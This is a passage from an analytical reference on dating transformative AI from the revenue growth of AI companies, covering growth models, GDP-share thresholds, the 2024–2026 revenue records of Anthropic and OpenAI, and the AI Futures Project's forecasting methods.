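AI's share therefore peaks at about 7% in 2064 and then declines, although revenue keeps rising. After adjusting for inflation, $55 trillion in 2064 would be worth roughly $22 trillion at today's prices. Near the peak, small increases in the threshold delay the date by many years. Raising it from 3% to 5% adds seven years, and raising it from 5% to 7% adds another thirteen.

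The same steps give a general formula, with W0 for today's world GDP:

peak share = (R0 ÷ W0) × (g0 ÷ γ)^(1 ÷ k) × e^(−(1 − γ ÷ g0) ÷ k)

At a 30% slowdown, 1 ÷ k is 1.94, so the peak share is roughly proportional to the square of g0 ÷ γ. If GDP grows 3% a year instead of 5%, the peak rises from 7% to 18% and comes after 64 years. Revenue reaches a 10% share after 25 years, in 2051, if GDP grows 3% a year, but never does if GDP grows 5%, even though this difference in growth has nothing to do with AI. The slowdown matters even more. With GDP growing 5% a year, the peak is 88% for a slowdown of 20% per doubling and 2% for a slowdown of 40%.

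If AI revenue peaked at 7% of world GDP, the industry could be about as large, relative to the economy, as the internet industry is now. Erdil puts the worldwide revenue of internet companies at under $1 billion in 1990, $800 billion in 2000 and less than $10 trillion today. That revenue doubled every year for a decade, then grew much more slowly for a quarter-century, and is now less than 9% of world GDP. Few people would compare an industry of that size with the Industrial Revolution based on its revenue alone.

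The growth paths with a ceiling give a similar result more quickly. A ceiling of $18 trillion is 15% of world GDP today but would be less than 6% in twenty years. It is hard to say whether that prediction is sensible, because whatever limits spending on AI would probably loosen as the world got richer.

### What if AI speeds up the economy?

All of this assumes GDP grows 5% a year however much AI companies earn, which can't be right for high thresholds. If revenue keeps tripling, it passes 4.4% of world GDP in the spring of 2030, and from then on it would grow by more dollars a year than the world economy. Either people would have to spend less on everything else, or GDP would have to grow faster than 5%. You and Bye give a similar date for a related milestone. They calculate that, on the current trend, the leading labs' revenue will match a year's growth in the world economy in less than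 four years.

One critic rejected revenue extrapolation because it can conflict with the GDP trend. Anthropic's revenue had grown 300-fold in three years, and six more years at that pace would take it to $2.7 quadrillion, more than 24 times world GDP. The two trends cannot both continue, so the critic wanted a causal argument instead of further extrapolation. That is fair, but the contradiction doesn't show which trend will break, and transformative AI would by definition break the GDP trend.

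Forecasts of how much AI will add to growth differ widely. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise US GDP by less than 2% over ten years, with people who think world output could grow by more than 30% a year. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists intermediate estimates, including an extra 1.5% a year from Goldman Sachs and 2.8% from the economists Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. In simulations by RAND, a research organization, AI that can fully replace human workers adds an average of 3.8 percentage points more to annual growth than AI that only assists them. RAND treats this as an upper bound on the benefits because it assumes developers make such systems safe. Amodei's figure is 10% to 15% a year, according to OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, which also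 quotes the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner on growth of 30% a year and beyond.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, review the case for a roughly tenfold acceleration in economic growth, comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. They identify three drivers. Companies could add AI workers as the economy grew, which would bring back increasing returns to scale, where doubling every input more than doubles output. The AI workforce could also expand very fast, and automating many jobs within a short period would produce a large jump in output. They weigh these drivers against nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks.

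If revenue follows the same path, faster GDP growth delays the date when it reaches a given share of world GDP. The next table keeps Erdil's revenue path and changes only the growth of world GDP. It uses each growth forecast as if it covered the whole world, was in current dollars, and held until revenue reached the threshold.

| World GDP growth per year | Where the figure comes from | Peak AI share | Years until the peak |
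|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | IMF projections | 7.2% | 38 |
| 6.5% | 5% plus the Goldman Sachs estimate | 4.5% | 29 |
| 8.8% | 5% plus the RAND average | 2.6% | 21 |
| 15% | Top of Amodei's range | 1.1% | 12 |
| 30% | Aschenbrenner | 0.4% | 6 |

The more AI accelerates the economy, the smaller a given amount of AI revenue is as a share of world GDP. In the RAND row, world GDP at the peak is more than twice what it would have been at 5% growth, yet AI revenue never reaches 3% of it. Someone using a 3% threshold would conclude that transformative AI had not arrived. The table exaggerates the effect, because AI companies would surely sell more in a booming economy. Even so, a threshold based on share of GDP can miss transformative AI, because AI can enlarge the economy without AI companies collecting much of the gain.

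Greenblatt's multiplier makes this more precise and lets revenue and GDP rise together. Let m be the dollars that AI adds to GDP per dollar of revenue, and W what GDP would have been without AI. Then:

AI's share of GDP = R ÷ (W + m × R)

However large R becomes, this share stays below 1 ÷ m. If m is ten, as Greenblatt guesses, AI revenue can never reach 10% of GDP, even if it triples every year forever. When revenue reaches 5% of GDP at the time, it equals a tenth of W, and the gain, at ten times revenue, has doubled the economy. When revenue reaches 5% of today's GDP, the gain is only half the size of today's economy. A threshold of "5% of GDP" therefore implies twice the gain if it means GDP at the time rather than GDP today.

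If revenue triples every year, the two dates are still less than a year apart. Revenue reaches $6 trillion after 3.5 years and 5% of the enlarged GDP after 4.3. With a 30% slowdown and a multiplier of ten, AI's share peaks at 4.2% and never reaches 5%, even though AI would at that point be making the world economy about 72% larger than it would otherwise be. A share of GDP at the time therefore seems a poor sign of transformative AI in the cases where AI is most transformative. GDP growth itself would be a better sign.

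### Which kind the published forecasts use

The published forecasts all use fixed sums, even where the wording suggests a share of world GDP. Larsen justifies $10 trillion by comparing it with current world GDP. You and Bye extrapolate to the size of the current world economy. The AI Futures Project describes its threshold as most of world GDP but uses a fixed $100 trillion. Letting that sum grow by 5% a year would delay the project's date by less than three months.

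Greenblatt's milestone of 20% of US GDP is $6 trillion, calculated from a $30 trillion economy before AI adds anything to it, though it also sounds like a share of GDP at the time the milestone is reached. For AI to make up 20% of the enlarged economy, it would have to add $7.5 trillion, and the revenue threshold would rise from $600 billion to $750 billion. If revenue grows 3× a year, reaching the higher threshold takes between two and three extra months.

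The choice matters far more for Erdil, because he expects growth to slow. His $20 trillion threshold is roughly what remote workers earn today, and wages tend to rise with prices and output. If the threshold rises only with inflation, at about 2.4% a year, the wait in the base case with his 30% slowdown increases from 22 years to 34. If it rises with GDP, it stays at a sixth of the world economy, which is more than twice the highest share that revenue ever reaches. Revenue would reach a sixth only if the slowdown were below about 26% per doubling.

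Ordinary GDP growth until then fits Erdil's view that the economy will accelerate only after broad automation. But wages might not keep pace with GDP in the meantime. If competition from AI systems pushes down pay for remote work, the sum that AI companies need to replace could grow slowly or even shrink, and a fixed $20 trillion would be more accurate than a share of GDP.

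## Does the revenue record show which growth model is right?

Not yet. Forecasters who expect transformative AI in years and those who expect it in decades disagree mainly about the slowdown per doubling, and the revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI since 2023 gives very different values for it depending on which months a forecaster compares. Until August 2026 their combined growth rate rose by roughly 15% with each doubling. It then fell by about half within a single doubling. (These estimates, like the other paces and predictions worked out below, are this reference's own calculations.)

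### The record since 2023

You and Bye follow the two companies' combined run rate from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $105 billion in August 2026. The last row of the table adds the base case.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Combined | Yearly growth multiple since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $0.1 billion | $2 billion | $2.1 billion | |
| Start of 2025 | $1 billion | $5.5 billion | $6.5 billion | 3.1× |
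| Start of 2026 | $9 billion | $21 billion | $30 billion | 4.7× |
| August 2026 | $65 billion | just over $40 billion | $105 billion | 7.5× |
| End of October 2026 | $81 billion | almost $50 billion | $130 billion | 2.8× |

Most of the acceleration came from Anthropic, while OpenAI's growth has been steadier. Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) puts OpenAI's growth at 13.8× a year for most of 2023 and 3.2× a year from then until August 2025. If the 3.2× pace had continued, OpenAI's run rate would have been about $50 billion at the end of September 2026, almost exactly the reported figure. It would have reached $61 billion by the end of November, but according to Forlini it was still about $50 billion.

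OpenAI told investors in October that its run rate would reach at least $70 billion by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI expects a $70bn revenue run rate by year-end, Bloomberg reports* (Dina, 2026). Reaching that now would take a 40% rise in December alone. Some of OpenAI's lost growth may have gone to Google, which is outside the series, since Forlini reports that Google's newest model is gaining market share. If so, the combined figure understates how fast the industry is growing.

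Anthropic's run rate was $47 billion in May and $65 billion at the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). It then rose to $81 billion by the end of October, an annualized pace of 2.4×. Growth was slower in August and September, at an annualized 1.7×, and faster in October, at 4.9×.

Quarterly revenue makes the slowdown look milder. Anthropic's revenue was $787 million in the second quarter of 2025, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, and $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). It then rose to $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $17.0 billion in the third. That last increase is equivalent to growth of 4.6× a year. The two measures can both be right because they cover different months. Comparing the second quarter with the third amounts to comparing mid-May with mid-August,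 which includes the rapid growth of early summer but misses most of the slower growth that followed.

The Information reported that OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter, to $10 billion. The two companies' combined revenue rose from about $18.3 billion to $27.0 billion, a pace of 4.7× a year. Growth appears to have returned to its 2025 pace if measured only by quarterly revenue, but to have dropped below its 2024 pace if measured only by run rates since August.

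### Estimating the slowdown per doubling

To estimate the slowdown, a forecaster compares the growth rates in two periods and works out the percentage change per doubling of revenue between their midpoints. The combined growth rate was 2.01 from January to August 2026 (7.5× a year) and 1.03 from August to October (2.8× a year). The midpoints are 1.06 doublings apart, so the slowdown is 47% per doubling, but other choices of period give very different answers.

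| Revenue measure | Periods compared | Change in growth rate per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Combined run rate | 2024 and 2025 | +18% |
| Combined run rate | 2025 and January–August 2026 | +14% |
| Combined run rate | January–March 2026 and April–August 2026 | −22% to −31% |
| Combined run rate | January–August 2026 and August–October 2026 | −47% |
| Combined run rate | 2024 and August–October 2026 | −2% |
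| OpenAI's run rate | March–December 2023 and January 2024–August 2025 | −24% |
| Anthropic's quarterly revenue | Rise to the second quarter of 2026 and rise to the third | −60% |

Comparing the start of the combined record with its end gives a slowdown of 2% per doubling, which is practically constant growth. The base case then reaches $20 trillion in about 5 years, compared with about a century using the 47% slowdown from the last few months.

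The third row has a range because the dates are slightly uncertain. You and Bye put combined revenue at about $55 billion at the end of March and say it took around four months to double again. But the $105 billion combines an Anthropic figure from the end of July with an OpenAI figure from mid-August, so the period could be two weeks longer. The slowdown is 22% if the period was four months and 31% if it was four and a half. In the base case, those two weeks move the $20 trillion date from about 13 years away to about 24. You and Bye warn against taking such calculations literally.

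### Why a short record gives unstable estimates

Suppose revenue triples every year with no slowdown, and a forecaster has three run rates taken three months apart. If the middle one is 5% too high, growth seems to fall from 3.6× a year to 2.5×. The growth rate then appears to drop by 60% with each doubling of revenue, a steeper slowdown than under linear growth. If the middle one is 5% too low, growth seems to speed up from 2.4× a year to 3.7×.

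The error has such a large effect because the middle figure ends one period and begins the next, so it raises one growth rate and lowers the other. Converting a three-month change to a yearly rate magnifies the error, and so does scaling up to a full doubling, since revenue rises by only 0.4 of a doubling between the two midpoints. With year-long periods, the same 5% error produces an apparent slowdown of only 5% or 6%.

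Errors of that size are easy to find in the record. Dina reports that OpenAI's August figure included income from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models, although OpenAI had stopped receiving that income around April. According to Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, the run rate rose by 70% over the third quarter. If it rose evenly to almost $50 billion, it was about $38 billion in mid-August, not $40 billion. Using $38 billion lowers the latest slowdown from 47% per doubling to 42%.

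Revenue growth may also vary by season. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter, and expects Anthropic's growth to pick up in the fourth. Growth has been so fast that an ordinary summer dip would be hard to see in a single year's figures.

Better accounts would be of limited help. Anthropic went public in November and will have to publish quarterly results, and OpenAI plans to follow in 2027. But with three figures taken three months apart, a 1% error in the middle one can still produce an apparent slowdown of 17% per doubling. A forecaster needs periods of about a year, and the combined series has only two complete ones.

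Growth may also not slow smoothly. Epoch AI compared two models of OpenAI's revenue, one with a single growth rate and one with a break between two rates, using a statistical test that penalizes the more complex model. The test favored a break at the end of 2023. It did not include a gradual slowdown, so it can't rule one out, but within the second period OpenAI's growth stayed close to 3.2× a year while revenue rose more than sixfold. A slowdown of 24% per doubling describes the average change between the two periods, but growth did not follow that pattern within either period.

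### Industries and companies that slowed down

Erdil's main historical example is the internet industry, whose growth slowed about tenfold after the dotcom boom. He counts at most two doublings of its inflation-adjusted revenue since 2000, compared with ten in the decade before.

The example is better evidence that growth will slow than that it will slow by a steady 30% per doubling. If growth was fairly even during the 1990s, a forecaster measuring the slowdown in early 2000 would have found almost none, despite having ten years of data. AI could follow the same course. Suppose that revenue in the base case keeps tripling until it reaches $800 billion, the level of internet revenue in 2000, and that its growth rate then drops by nine tenths. The drop would come in June 2028, and revenue would reach $1 trillion in 2030 but $10 trillion only in 2051. Until mid-2028, the revenue record would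 look the same as it would under constant growth.

Company histories give a similar warning. In 2025 Epoch AI looked for US companies that had grown from about $10 billion in yearly revenue to $100 billion in less than a decade, and found seven in fifty years. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years each, and the median growth multiple among the seven was 1.3× a year. Companies that merely doubled in a year from above $10 billion were also rare. Besides Nvidia, the search found Gilead Sciences, which had a new hepatitis C drug, and Cheniere Energy, which benefited from a jump in gas prices. Revenue at both leveled off and fell within two years. (The search relied largely on questions put to AI models, with manual spot checks, so it may have missed some cases.)

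OpenAI was planning at the time to grow its annual revenue from $13 billion to $100 billion in three years. Epoch AI thought it would probably fail, because no company had done it. The plan called for about $30 billion in 2026. OpenAI took in roughly $6.7 billion in the second quarter and $10 billion in the third, and it will take in another $12.5 billion in the fourth if its annual run rate stays at $50 billion. Those three quarters add up to about $29 billion, so with the first quarter included, OpenAI should beat its 2026 target despite the recent stagnation. Growth at the historical median of 1.3× would have produced $17 billion.

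Anthropic's growth has been more extreme, with its run rate rising from $9 billion to $81 billion in ten months. A run rate isn't a year of earned revenue, so the comparison with Tesla and Meta makes Anthropic's growth look slightly better than it was. Even so, the histories of other large companies have been a poor guide to AI revenue up to this size. They could still be a good guide above a few hundred billion dollars, where the two companies would need customers to spend as much with them as they now spend with the biggest retailers and technology firms.

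### What Anthropic expects

According to Ehsan's summary, Anthropic warns in the amended version of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, that growth in the run rate "will slow, possibly sharply". The summary gives no date or size for the slowdown, so the warning is compatible with every path except constant or accelerating growth. The warning is also partly routine, because companies list risks in these documents to protect themselves against lawsuits. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counts 94 pages of risks in Anthropic's filing.

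Anthropic's projection for 2028 is more informative. According to Reuters, the company expected revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion that year. Starting from $81 billion, 2028 revenue would be about $530 billion if it tripled every year, about $300 billion if growth slowed by 30% per doubling, and about $230 billion if growth were linear. Anthropic's projection is lower than all three.

It is hard to know how much weight to give the projection, which became public in August, before the run rate reached $81 billion. Anthropic also had reasons to forecast too high or too low, since a high forecast raises the share price and a missed one lowers it later. Still, investors were valuing the company on numbers that imply growth of about 1.7× a year from its October run rate, well below the base case.

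### The computing-capacity limit

AI companies' revenue is the amount of computing power they use to serve customers multiplied by what they earn per unit of it, so revenue's growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of the two. Erdil argued in 2025 that only the amount of computing power was growing. The industry earned about $10,000 a year for each H100 (a widely used Nvidia chip) or its equivalent, and he found that this had stayed fairly constant since ChatGPT came out, even though the models had become much better. He saw no reason to expect a large increase before AI automated the economy, and wouldn't have been surprised by a fall.

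If that were still true, revenue could grow only as fast as the computing available to customers. The commenter who doubted Larsen's trend expected Anthropic's computing power to roughly triple in 2027. That would be enough for the base case, but revenue growth would not return to 7.5× a year unless revenue per unit of computing also rose to 2.5 times its previous level.

Revenue per unit of compute has almost certainly risen since Erdil wrote. From the start of 2025 to the end of October 2026, the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI rose twentyfold, while Nvidia's annualized sales about tripled. The world's stock of AI chips has grown by more than that, because chips accumulate and newer ones provide more computing power per dollar, but it is very unlikely to have grown twentyfold. Part of the difference may come from the two companies using a larger share of the world's chips or moving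 chips from research to serving customers, and neither shift can continue for long.

Anthropic's accounts give mixed evidence. Parekh reads the original filing as showing that revenue now outpaces computing costs, but that comparison ends with the second quarter, when Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million. Ehsan reports an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter, and Nolan also describes a jump in costs.

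The limit looks more serious over several years. Anthropic has signed commitments worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes. If its revenue triples every year until then, Anthropic will take in about $7.1 trillion, and the $451.6 billion will equal only 6% of it. With a 30% slowdown per doubling, revenue will be about $1.7 trillion and the share 27%. The contracts signed so far therefore fit the slower path better, unless each unit of computing brings in far more revenue. Anthropic can sign more contracts, and Mowshowitz expects that it will need to. But someone would have to build the data centers, and tripling becomes physically harder at larger scales.

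### Predictions of slowing that failed

Nvidia's revenue was the evidence Erdil trusted most, and it has since gone against him. Nvidia's latest quarter annualizes to $463 billion, far above the straight line he described in April 2025. Starting from about $150 billion at the beginning of 2025 and from the growth rates that fit Erdil's own extrapolation, his three paths give these figures seven quarters later:

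| Nvidia's path from early 2025 | Annualized revenue after seven quarters |
|---|---|
| Linear growth | $290 billion |
| 30% slowdown per doubling | $340 billion to $385 billion |
| Constant growth at 1.8× to 2.0× a year | $420 billion to $504 billion |
| **Actual** | **$463 billion** |

Nvidia's revenue has grown by about 1.9× a year, in the middle of the range for constant growth, which Erdil had called unrealistic. Growth seemed linear over eight quarters of data, but revenue did not follow that line in the next seven. However, Nvidia's sales are other companies' investments, so they reflect how much revenue the buyers expect, and many buyers can be wrong at the same time, as they were in 2000.

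Other doubters have had similar trouble. Erdil wrote that he would be surprised if AI revenue kept at least doubling every year for eight years. At the time, he put that revenue in the low tens of billions of dollars. By June 2026, Exponential View estimated it at about $175 billion, so it far more than doubled in the first of the eight years. The commenter who expected computing capacity to hold Anthropic back admitted surprise when the company's revenue tripled in three months, but stood by the reasoning.

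A run of failed predictions of a slowdown is weaker evidence against one than it seems, because every such prediction fails until the slowdown comes. Someone who predicted the end of the internet boom in 1996, 1997 and 1998 would have been wrong each time, but the boom did eventually end. Some recent forecasts have also been too high, as OpenAI's forecast of its own run rate was in November.

A better argument against a steady slowdown is that growth seems to depend more on what the models can do than on how large the companies are. You and Bye attribute the 2026 surge to better coding agents, and insiders blame a disappointing model for OpenAI's flat autumn. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's weaker third quarter to a period when its models were weaker relative to competitors'. In Erdil's formula, size alone slows growth. If model quality matters more, growth could pick up again at any size,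 as it does on a path of stacked S-curves.

Some of these swings were only customers moving from one company to the other, though. OpenAI grew fast in the third quarter while Anthropic struggled, and in October Anthropic sped up while OpenAI's revenue stayed flat. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate gives an idea of when the industry will need new markets. It assumed that AI products could make all work that can be done remotely 10% more productive and that the seller would keep a tenth of the gain, which came to about $220 billion a year. In the base case, the two companies pass that figure in April 2027. To grow much beyond it, they would have to raise productivity by more than 10%, keep more of the gain, or sell to people whose work can't be done remotely.

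### What each model predicts for 2027 and 2028

In the next table, all the growth models start from $130 billion and the same growth rate, so the differences come only from how growth changes afterward.

| Growth model | October 2027 | October 2028 | Growth in the second year | $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate rises 10% per doubling | $428 billion | $1,780 billion | 4.2× | 2029 |
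| Constant growth | $390 billion | $1,170 billion | 3.0× | 2030 |
| Logistic curve with a $12 trillion ceiling | $386 billion | $1,100 billion | 2.8× | 2032 |
| 3×, 2× and 1.5×, then 25% a year | $390 billion | $780 billion | 2.0× | 2039 |
| 10% slowdown per doubling | $359 billion | $866 billion | 2.4× | 2032 |
| Growth rate falls 20% a year | $348 billion | $765 billion | 2.2× | 2036 |
| 20% slowdown per doubling | $333 billion | $685 billion | 2.1× | 2035 |
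| 30% slowdown per doubling | $310 billion | $565 billion | 1.8× | 2041 |
| Linear growth | $273 billion | $416 billion | 1.5× | 2095 |

Revenue in October 2027 will do little to show which growth model is right. Projections with 20% and 30% slowdowns differ by $23 billion at that point, about as much as the choice of accounting rule for OpenAI's cloud sales changes the total. The $300 billion mark that You and Bye suggest watching doesn't distinguish the models any better, because revenue passes it in August 2027 with constant growth and only two months later with a 30% slowdown.

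The starting growth rate is also uncertain, and a wrong estimate of it can hide a slowdown. If revenue is growing 3.8× a year now and growth slows by 30% per doubling, revenue in October 2027 will be $359 billion, the same as if growth had started at 3× and slowed by 10% per doubling. The two paths separate in the following year, when the first rises to about $700 billion and the second to $866 billion. The first path takes about 18 years to reach $20 trillion, while the second takes about 7.

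The change in growth between the first year and the second is more informative than the level of revenue at the end of either year. A combined run rate above $1 trillion in October 2028, after two years of similar growth, would be strong evidence against a slowdown of 10% or more per doubling. A run rate below $600 billion would be harder to interpret, because it would fit both Erdil's 30% slowdown per doubling and a pause before the next wave of adoption. A forecaster might have to wait until 2029 or 2030 to see whether growth picked up again.

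## How can a forecast combine doubts about threshold and growth?

The revenue record leaves the growth model open, and forecasters still disagree about the threshold, so a forecast has to allow for both doubts at once. Together they widen the range of dates far more than either does alone. Take a threshold of $1 trillion and constant growth, which give a wait of 1.9 years. Raising the threshold to $100 trillion adds 4.2 years. Keeping the threshold at $1 trillion and switching to a 30% slowdown per doubling adds 1.4 years. If the two effects simply added up, making both changes would give a wait of 7.5 years, but it gives 52. (These figures, like the other waits, dates and percentages worked out from the base case below, are this reference's own calculations.)

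A higher threshold adds doublings and a slowdown stretches the late doublings most, so the two effects multiply. The dates from the two growth models differ by 1.4 years at $1 trillion, 11 years at $10 trillion and 46 years at $100 trillion. A forecaster who is confident that $1 trillion is enough can therefore nearly ignore the growth model, and one who is confident of constant growth can nearly ignore the threshold. A forecaster who is unsure of both faces a much wider range of dates.

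### How much each input matters

The next table starts from a threshold of $10 trillion, which revenue reaches after 4.0 years with constant growth and 14.8 years with the slowdown. Each row changes only one input.

| Change | Effect with constant growth | Effect with 30% slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Starting revenue of $150 billion, not $130 billion | 0.13 years earlier | 1.2 years earlier |
| Starting growth of 7.5× a year, not 3× | 1.8 years earlier | 6.7 years earlier |
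| Starting growth of 2× a year, not 3× | 2.3 years later | 8.6 years later |
| Threshold of $1 trillion | 2.1 years earlier | 11.5 years earlier |
| Threshold of $20 trillion | 0.6 years later | 7.1 years later |
| Threshold of $100 trillion | 2.1 years later | 37.5 years later |

The starting revenue matters least in both columns, although journalists and investors argue about it more than any other input. Even with the slowdown, it moves the date by little more than a year, while the choice of growth model moves it by 11 years. A forecaster with limited time should therefore spend little of it on OpenAI's accounts.

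Every effect in the right-hand column is larger, so a forecaster who expects a slowdown needs to choose each assumption more carefully. Raising the threshold from $10 trillion to $20 trillion barely changes the date under constant growth, but with the slowdown it delays the date by seven years, about as much as starting at 3× growth instead of 7.5×.

### A worked example

One way to carry both doubts through to a date is to give each possibility a probability. Suppose a forecaster thinks the threshold lies somewhere between $1 trillion and $100 trillion and spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that $1 trillion to $10 trillion is exactly as likely as $10 trillion to $100 trillion. Suppose also that constant growth and the 30% slowdown each get half the weight. The chance that revenue has passed the threshold by a given date then takes three steps to work out, here for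 the end of October 2031:

1. Constant growth takes revenue to $31.6 trillion by then, and the slowdown takes it to $1.76 trillion.
2. On the logarithmic scale, $31.6 trillion is 75% of the way from $1 trillion to $100 trillion, so there is a 75% chance that the threshold lies below it. For $1.76 trillion the chance is 12%.
3. The average of 75% and 12% is 44%.

Repeating this for other dates gives the full forecast. The 10th percentile is July 2029, 2.7 years away, which means there is a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives before then. The median is April 2032, 5.4 years away, and the 90th percentile is 2058, 32 years away.

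The median is close to the constant-growth dates because those dates are close together. With constant growth, revenue passes every threshold in the range by November 2032, which accounts for 50% of the probability. The slowdown adds only another 9% by then. Almost all the later dates come from the slowdown, so it alone sets the 90th percentile. A forecaster who quotes only the median of 2032 hides the slowdown, which they considered as likely as constant growth.

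The weights are a judgment too, and they move the three figures in different ways.

| Weight on constant growth | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.3 years | 4.2 years | 6.0 years |
| 70% | 2.5 years | 4.7 years | 23 years |
| 50% | 2.7 years | 5.4 years | 32 years |
| 30% | 3.3 years | 8.2 years | 37 years |
| 10% | 4.0 years | 12.7 years | 40 years |

The weights barely affect the early end of the forecast, but they can move the late end by many years. Lowering the weight on constant growth from 90% to 70% moves the 90th percentile by 17 years, while lowering it from 30% to 10% moves it by only 3. So two forecasters who both think constant growth is the more likely path can publish medians six months apart and still have very different views about whether the 2040s are a serious possibility.

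An average date is a poor summary of the combined forecast. The median is October 2030 for constant growth and 2041 for the slowdown, and the midpoint, early 2036, is unlikely under both models. The forecast gives 2035 and 2036 together a chance of about 4%, compared with 15% for 2030 alone. Averaging every possible date, not only the medians, gives April 2038, but there is a 70% chance that revenue passes the threshold before then, because a few very distant dates pull the average up. If the forecaster included a path with a ceiling below the threshold, some of the dates would be "never" and the average would not exist, though the median would still be easy to find.

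Averaging the inputs causes an error in the opposite direction. A forecaster who assumes a 15% slowdown per doubling in every case, halfway between no slowdown and 30%, gets a median of 6.9 years, which looks reasonable. But the 90th percentile is 12.7 years, so the forecast loses its decades-long tail. It is safer to calculate the probabilities under each model separately and then average them.

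Both growth models could also be wrong. If the forecaster assigns a tenth of the probability to dates later than either model allows and splits the rest evenly between the two, the median rises by less than five months, to 5.8 years, but the 90th percentile rises from 32 years to 52.

### The AI Futures Project's method

The AI Futures Project does something similar with a much larger model. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added revenue as one of three ways to estimate the date of a milestone called Automated Coder, which is AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

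Their revenue method doesn't extend revenue through time directly. It first relates revenue to ability, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number:

1. The index stood at 161 in August and was rising by 15 points a year.
2. The leading developer's annualized revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points, and the method assumes that it remains an exponential function of the index.
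3. The forecaster guesses how much revenue the leading developer will have when Automated Coder arrives, and reads off the index level that goes with it.
4. The rest of the model simulates how fast ability improves and gives the date at which it reaches that level.

Unlike a plain extrapolation, a forecast based on the index can include causes that change revenue growth. If a shortage of data centers halved the index's rise to 7.5 points a year, revenue would grow about 3.2× a year instead of 10×. If AI sped up AI research, the index and revenue would both rise faster. Erdil's formula leaves out such causes.

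If revenue grows tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index rises 15 points a year, then revenue grows tenfold a year, as Anthropic's had for several years. Lifland and colleagues expected that growth to slow soon and used 5× to 7× a year as their median for current growth. With the index still rising 15 points a year, this implies that revenue needs about 18 to 21 points to grow tenfold. They made the adjustment by intuition because the method leaves out some of what drives revenue, such as the share of computing power a company uses to serve customers and its margin on each sale. They write that even with those held fixed, revenue might not be an exponential function of ability.

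The revenue level for Automated Coder is also a guess, but the AI Futures Project's results imply a rough value. Kokotajlo reports that all three methods gave him basically the same date, and a reader commenting on the project's post quoted a median of October 2027 for the method based on coding speed. If Anthropic's revenue grows steadily at 5× to 7× a year from $65 billion at the end of July, it will reach about $450 billion to $700 billion by that date, so the level would have to be in that range for the revenue method to agree.

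The growth model matters fairly little at a threshold that low. If Anthropic's revenue tripled every year from $81 billion, it would reach $450 billion in May 2028 and $700 billion in October 2028. With a 30% slowdown per doubling, it would reach those levels in May 2029 and June 2030. A date for automated coding estimated this way is uncertain by a couple of years, compared with half a century when the same revenue is extrapolated to $100 trillion.

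### Why revenue gets less weight than coding speed

The method that Lifland and colleagues trust most uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1× means no help, so they extrapolate the amount above 1. In the simple version, Kokotajlo's median inputs are an uplift of 2× today, a doubling time of five months for the amount above 1, and a threshold of 20× for Automated Coder. The amount above 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The full model gives an earlier date, partly because it includes AI speeding up the research.

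They prefer this method to the revenue method mainly because they have a clearer idea of where to stop. Their full model puts the stopping point at 32× instead of 20×, which delays the date by only three and a half months. With revenue growing 5× to 7× a year, Larsen's range of $100 billion to $10 trillion takes between 2.4 and 2.9 years to cross. Larsen gave that range for AGI, not automated coding, but nobody seems to have a well-founded way to narrow it by much. A comment under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) suggests that a natural threshold for automated coding is the point where revenue from AI coding is about to pass the combined income of all software engineers. This has the same weakness as Erdil's wage-based threshold, since AI companies may collect far less than the engineers earned.

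Uplift's drawback is that nobody knows its present value. A METR study found between 1.04× and 1.2×, which METR considered too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff put their own speedup at 4× in an internal survey in April, but people probably overestimate how much a tool helps them. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, 4× today gives September 2027 and 1.2× gives May 2029. So the doubt about uplift is mostly at the start of the extrapolation and the doubt about revenue is mostly at the end, which is a good reason to use both. It is a less obvious reason to prefer uplift, because doubt about the starting value shifts the date by 20 months, which is not much better than the two and a half years from doubt about the threshold. But researchers can improve their measurements of today's uplift, whereas no study can now measure how much revenue a future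 coding system will bring in.

The third method uses METR's time horizons, the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Like the revenue method, it is sensitive to the shape of growth. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), one parameter of the AI Futures Project's model could move the forecast date of Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. METR suspects that time horizons are too poorly defined to determine its value and, like the project, favors more direct measures such as uplift.

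Each of the project's forecasters chooses weights for the three methods, and the model combines the results as a weighted mixture. The worked example combines growth paths in the same way. According to the reader who quoted the model's website, Kokotajlo gives uplift a weight of 49.9%, so revenue and time horizons share the other 50.1%.

Kokotajlo took the agreement between the methods as a reason for a little more confidence. It justifies only a little because all three methods are used to choose the ability level at which Automated Coder arrives, and the same model then converts that level into a date. An error in the model's assumptions about computing power or research would therefore shift all three dates together. The forecasters also chose the revenue level and growth rate themselves. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but they acknowledge that they may have subconsciously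 favored their existing views.

Their overall forecasts, which include adjustments for things the model leaves out, have the same lopsided shape as the worked example.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
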